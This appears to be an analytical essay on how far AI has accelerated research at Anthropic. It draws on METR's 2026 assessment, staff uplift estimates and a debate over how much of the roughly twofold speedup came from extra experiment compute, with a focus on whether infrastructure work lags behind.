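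If a company rated its automation of each research task on Epoch AI's proposed list, the ratings would show whether monitoring runs and operating hardware were less automated than the rest. They would be more useful if the company rated small and large runs separately, because an agent that looks after a thousand small jobs without help may be no use when a network fault stops a single job on 10,000 GPUs.

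Anthropic has ratings for its 378 categories of research work but has published only totals. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates the company's data and finds that Claude would lead its internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A small category of work could still remain unautomated, and if research requires each type of work in fixed proportions, keeping even 5% of it human-only can reduce the predicted R&D speedup by more than a third.

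The bottleneck Anthropic does report is human code review, which can't keep up with the code agents write. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Review matters more for infrastructure than for most other work because a mistake in the code that launches or checkpoints a large run can waste days of computing. A company might let agents merge changes to an analysis script without human approval long before it lets them do the same with launch or checkpointing code. Infrastructure would then be automated late because of caution, even if AI were as good at it as at anything else.

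### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company short of infrastructure engineers should find it hard to accelerate. The best outside evidence on this is METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

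METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Measurement | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
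| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also unsurprising |

The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and progress on these may not carry over to messier work.

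Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz points out that one could argue from the public models alone that the pace jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise did not change. Including the newest internal models raises the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

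METR estimates AI's share at about 80% but calls this figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers go faster. Even the people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reads some of the same material differently from Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already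 have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of that risk report. The public one, from August, describes a significant speedup from AI, but by a factor of less than 2. The confidential one gives a central estimate slightly under 2 and treats a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. The difference is small, but it matters, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets it when its models improve twice as fast as before and it can plausibly attribute this to AI rather than to more compute.

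METR's most relevant finding for infrastructure is that no obvious bottleneck lies ahead in the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so the public can't tell whether METR looked at infrastructure work separately, or how many of the roughly fifteen people it interviewed keep clusters running. But if failed launches and broken runs had been holding back most research teams, at least some interviewees would probably have complained.

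### The uplift behind a doubling of progress

The more research has already sped up, the smaller the share of it that can still be going at its old speed. Using METR's finding this way first requires an estimate of researcher uplift. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, makes this estimate in three steps.

Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so if overall progress doubled, software progress must have more than doubled. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, but widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain. If experiment compute matters as much as labour and followed its old trend, uplift must be the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough estimate of the uplift needed today is therefore 10.

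Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. In a March 2026 poll, the median answer among 130 research employees was about 4. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Infrastructure work that still went at its old speed would seem very slow to them. An eight-hour stress test on a cluster, for example, would feel like 80 hours. Anthropic's researchers would surely notice such delays if they happened often.

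### How much of the acceleration came from extra compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that experiment compute follows its old trend. Once AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so extra experiment compute becomes more valuable and the company should buy more of it. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but growth in experiment compute remains a possible cause.

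Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule. Suppose AI makes labour K times as productive. By that rule, the value of one more chip is proportional to (labour/compute)^0.55. If chips cost the same however many the company uses, it should add them until the ratio of labour to compute is back where it started, which means K times as much compute. Software progress then speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI labour accounts for 55% of this and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, applies this split to METR's 80%. It attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour and 36% to compute, and the remaining 20% is unexplained in the model.

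The assumption about the price of chips is the weakest part, as Tadepalli acknowledges. A company gets more experiment compute by buying chips in a tight market or by taking them away from training and paying customers, and both get more expensive the further it goes. If the cost of an additional chip is proportional to compute^m, the same reasoning has the company increase compute by a factor of only K^(0.55/(0.55 + m)). AI's share of the combined effect is then

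(0.55 + m)/(1 + m)

AI's share is 55% when m is 0 and 80% when m is 1.25, meaning that the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.4-fold with every doubling of compute. According to Barlark, Tadepalli's own figure is about 2.5. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than Greenblatt's rule implies, AI's share stays below 75% even when that cost rises fourfold with every doubling.

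Another objection is that Anthropic may have reallocated its chips too slowly. For AI to get 80% of the credit, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because leading companies think constantly about how to divide their compute. A much larger exponent for labour would also restore METR's figure. But if companies spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, Epoch AI's estimates that staff cost less than research compute imply an exponent below 0.55.

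These replies all depend on what a well-run company would do. Tadepalli has no figures for how much experiment compute Anthropic added, and METR, which saw internal data, reached a different conclusion. Tadepalli and METR may also be answering different questions. If K is 2, AI labour and extra compute together double software progress, while AI labour alone would speed it up by a factor of 1.46. If the company bought the extra chips only because AI had made them worth having, there would have been no acceleration without AI, and METR could reasonably have credited AI with the whole doubling. Tadepalli considers this a possible reading of METR's estimate.

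The implied researcher uplift depends heavily on who is right. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast and compute has followed its old trend, Greenblatt's rule implies an uplift of 5.3. If the company instead scaled up its experiment compute in line with uplift, an uplift of 2.5 is enough to produce the same speedup. The next table shows how large the human-only share could be for each estimate of uplift. It uses the ceiling from the first section, which assumes that AI has made everything else infinitely fast and that people have moved to the work AI can't do, so the true share would have to be smaller.

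| Estimate | Uplift | Largest human-only share if σ = 0 | Largest share if σ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress 2.5× as fast, compute scaled up with uplift | 2.5 | 40% | 54% |
| Staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | 25% | 40% |
| Software progress 2.5× as fast, compute on its old trend | 5.3 | 19% | 33% |
| Cotra | 10 | 10% | 22% |
| Informal staff reports | 12 | 8% | 19% |

These limits apply to all work that AI has not sped up, including choosing research directions and reviewing code, and infrastructure engineering can be only part of that work. If Cotra is right, the 15% share from the earlier calculations is already too high under fixed proportions. But if Tadepalli is right, the acceleration could have happened even with a very large share of slow work, so it is weak evidence that infrastructure has kept up.

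Tadepalli's account also contains a different kind of evidence about infrastructure. Extra chips speed up research only if somebody can put them to use. If Anthropic did expand its experiment compute much faster than before and got the full benefit, its engineers and agents must have kept a rapidly growing number of research chips working. That would have taken more infrastructure work, unless most of the extra compute went to small experiments, which each need little.

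### Limited by ideas and compute, but not code

Remarks by Anthropic staff suggest that many of the extra experiments were small. Barlark quotes one researcher from METR's interviews as saying that people can "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and another who credits AI with letting them try many more experiments at the same time. A company that tries ten ideas at once is unlikely to give each one thousands of chips for weeks.

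A third researcher is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." The researcher may have left out infrastructure because it isn't a bottleneck, or may count it as code, in which case AI has removed that bottleneck too. Both readings count against the premise that infrastructure work is automated late.

But a reported shortage of "compute" could also be an infrastructure problem, because a researcher waiting in a queue may not know whether the company has too few chips or too many idle ones. The infrastructure engineers would know, and they would be more likely to report a shortage of staff, spare parts, or time on the full cluster to test a fix.

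Barlark reports that METR expects experiment compute not to be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. Tadepalli agrees, but only because Anthropic can keep adding more. That makes the physical side of infrastructure more important. A company can move chips from customers' work to experiments, and those chips are already installed and running. Once it has moved as many as it can spare, more experiment compute requires new clusters, and people have to install the machines, connect them and get them to work together before the first experiment can start. Anthropic lists chip production, power grids and bandwidth between chips among the things that might limit AI progress more than intelligence does.
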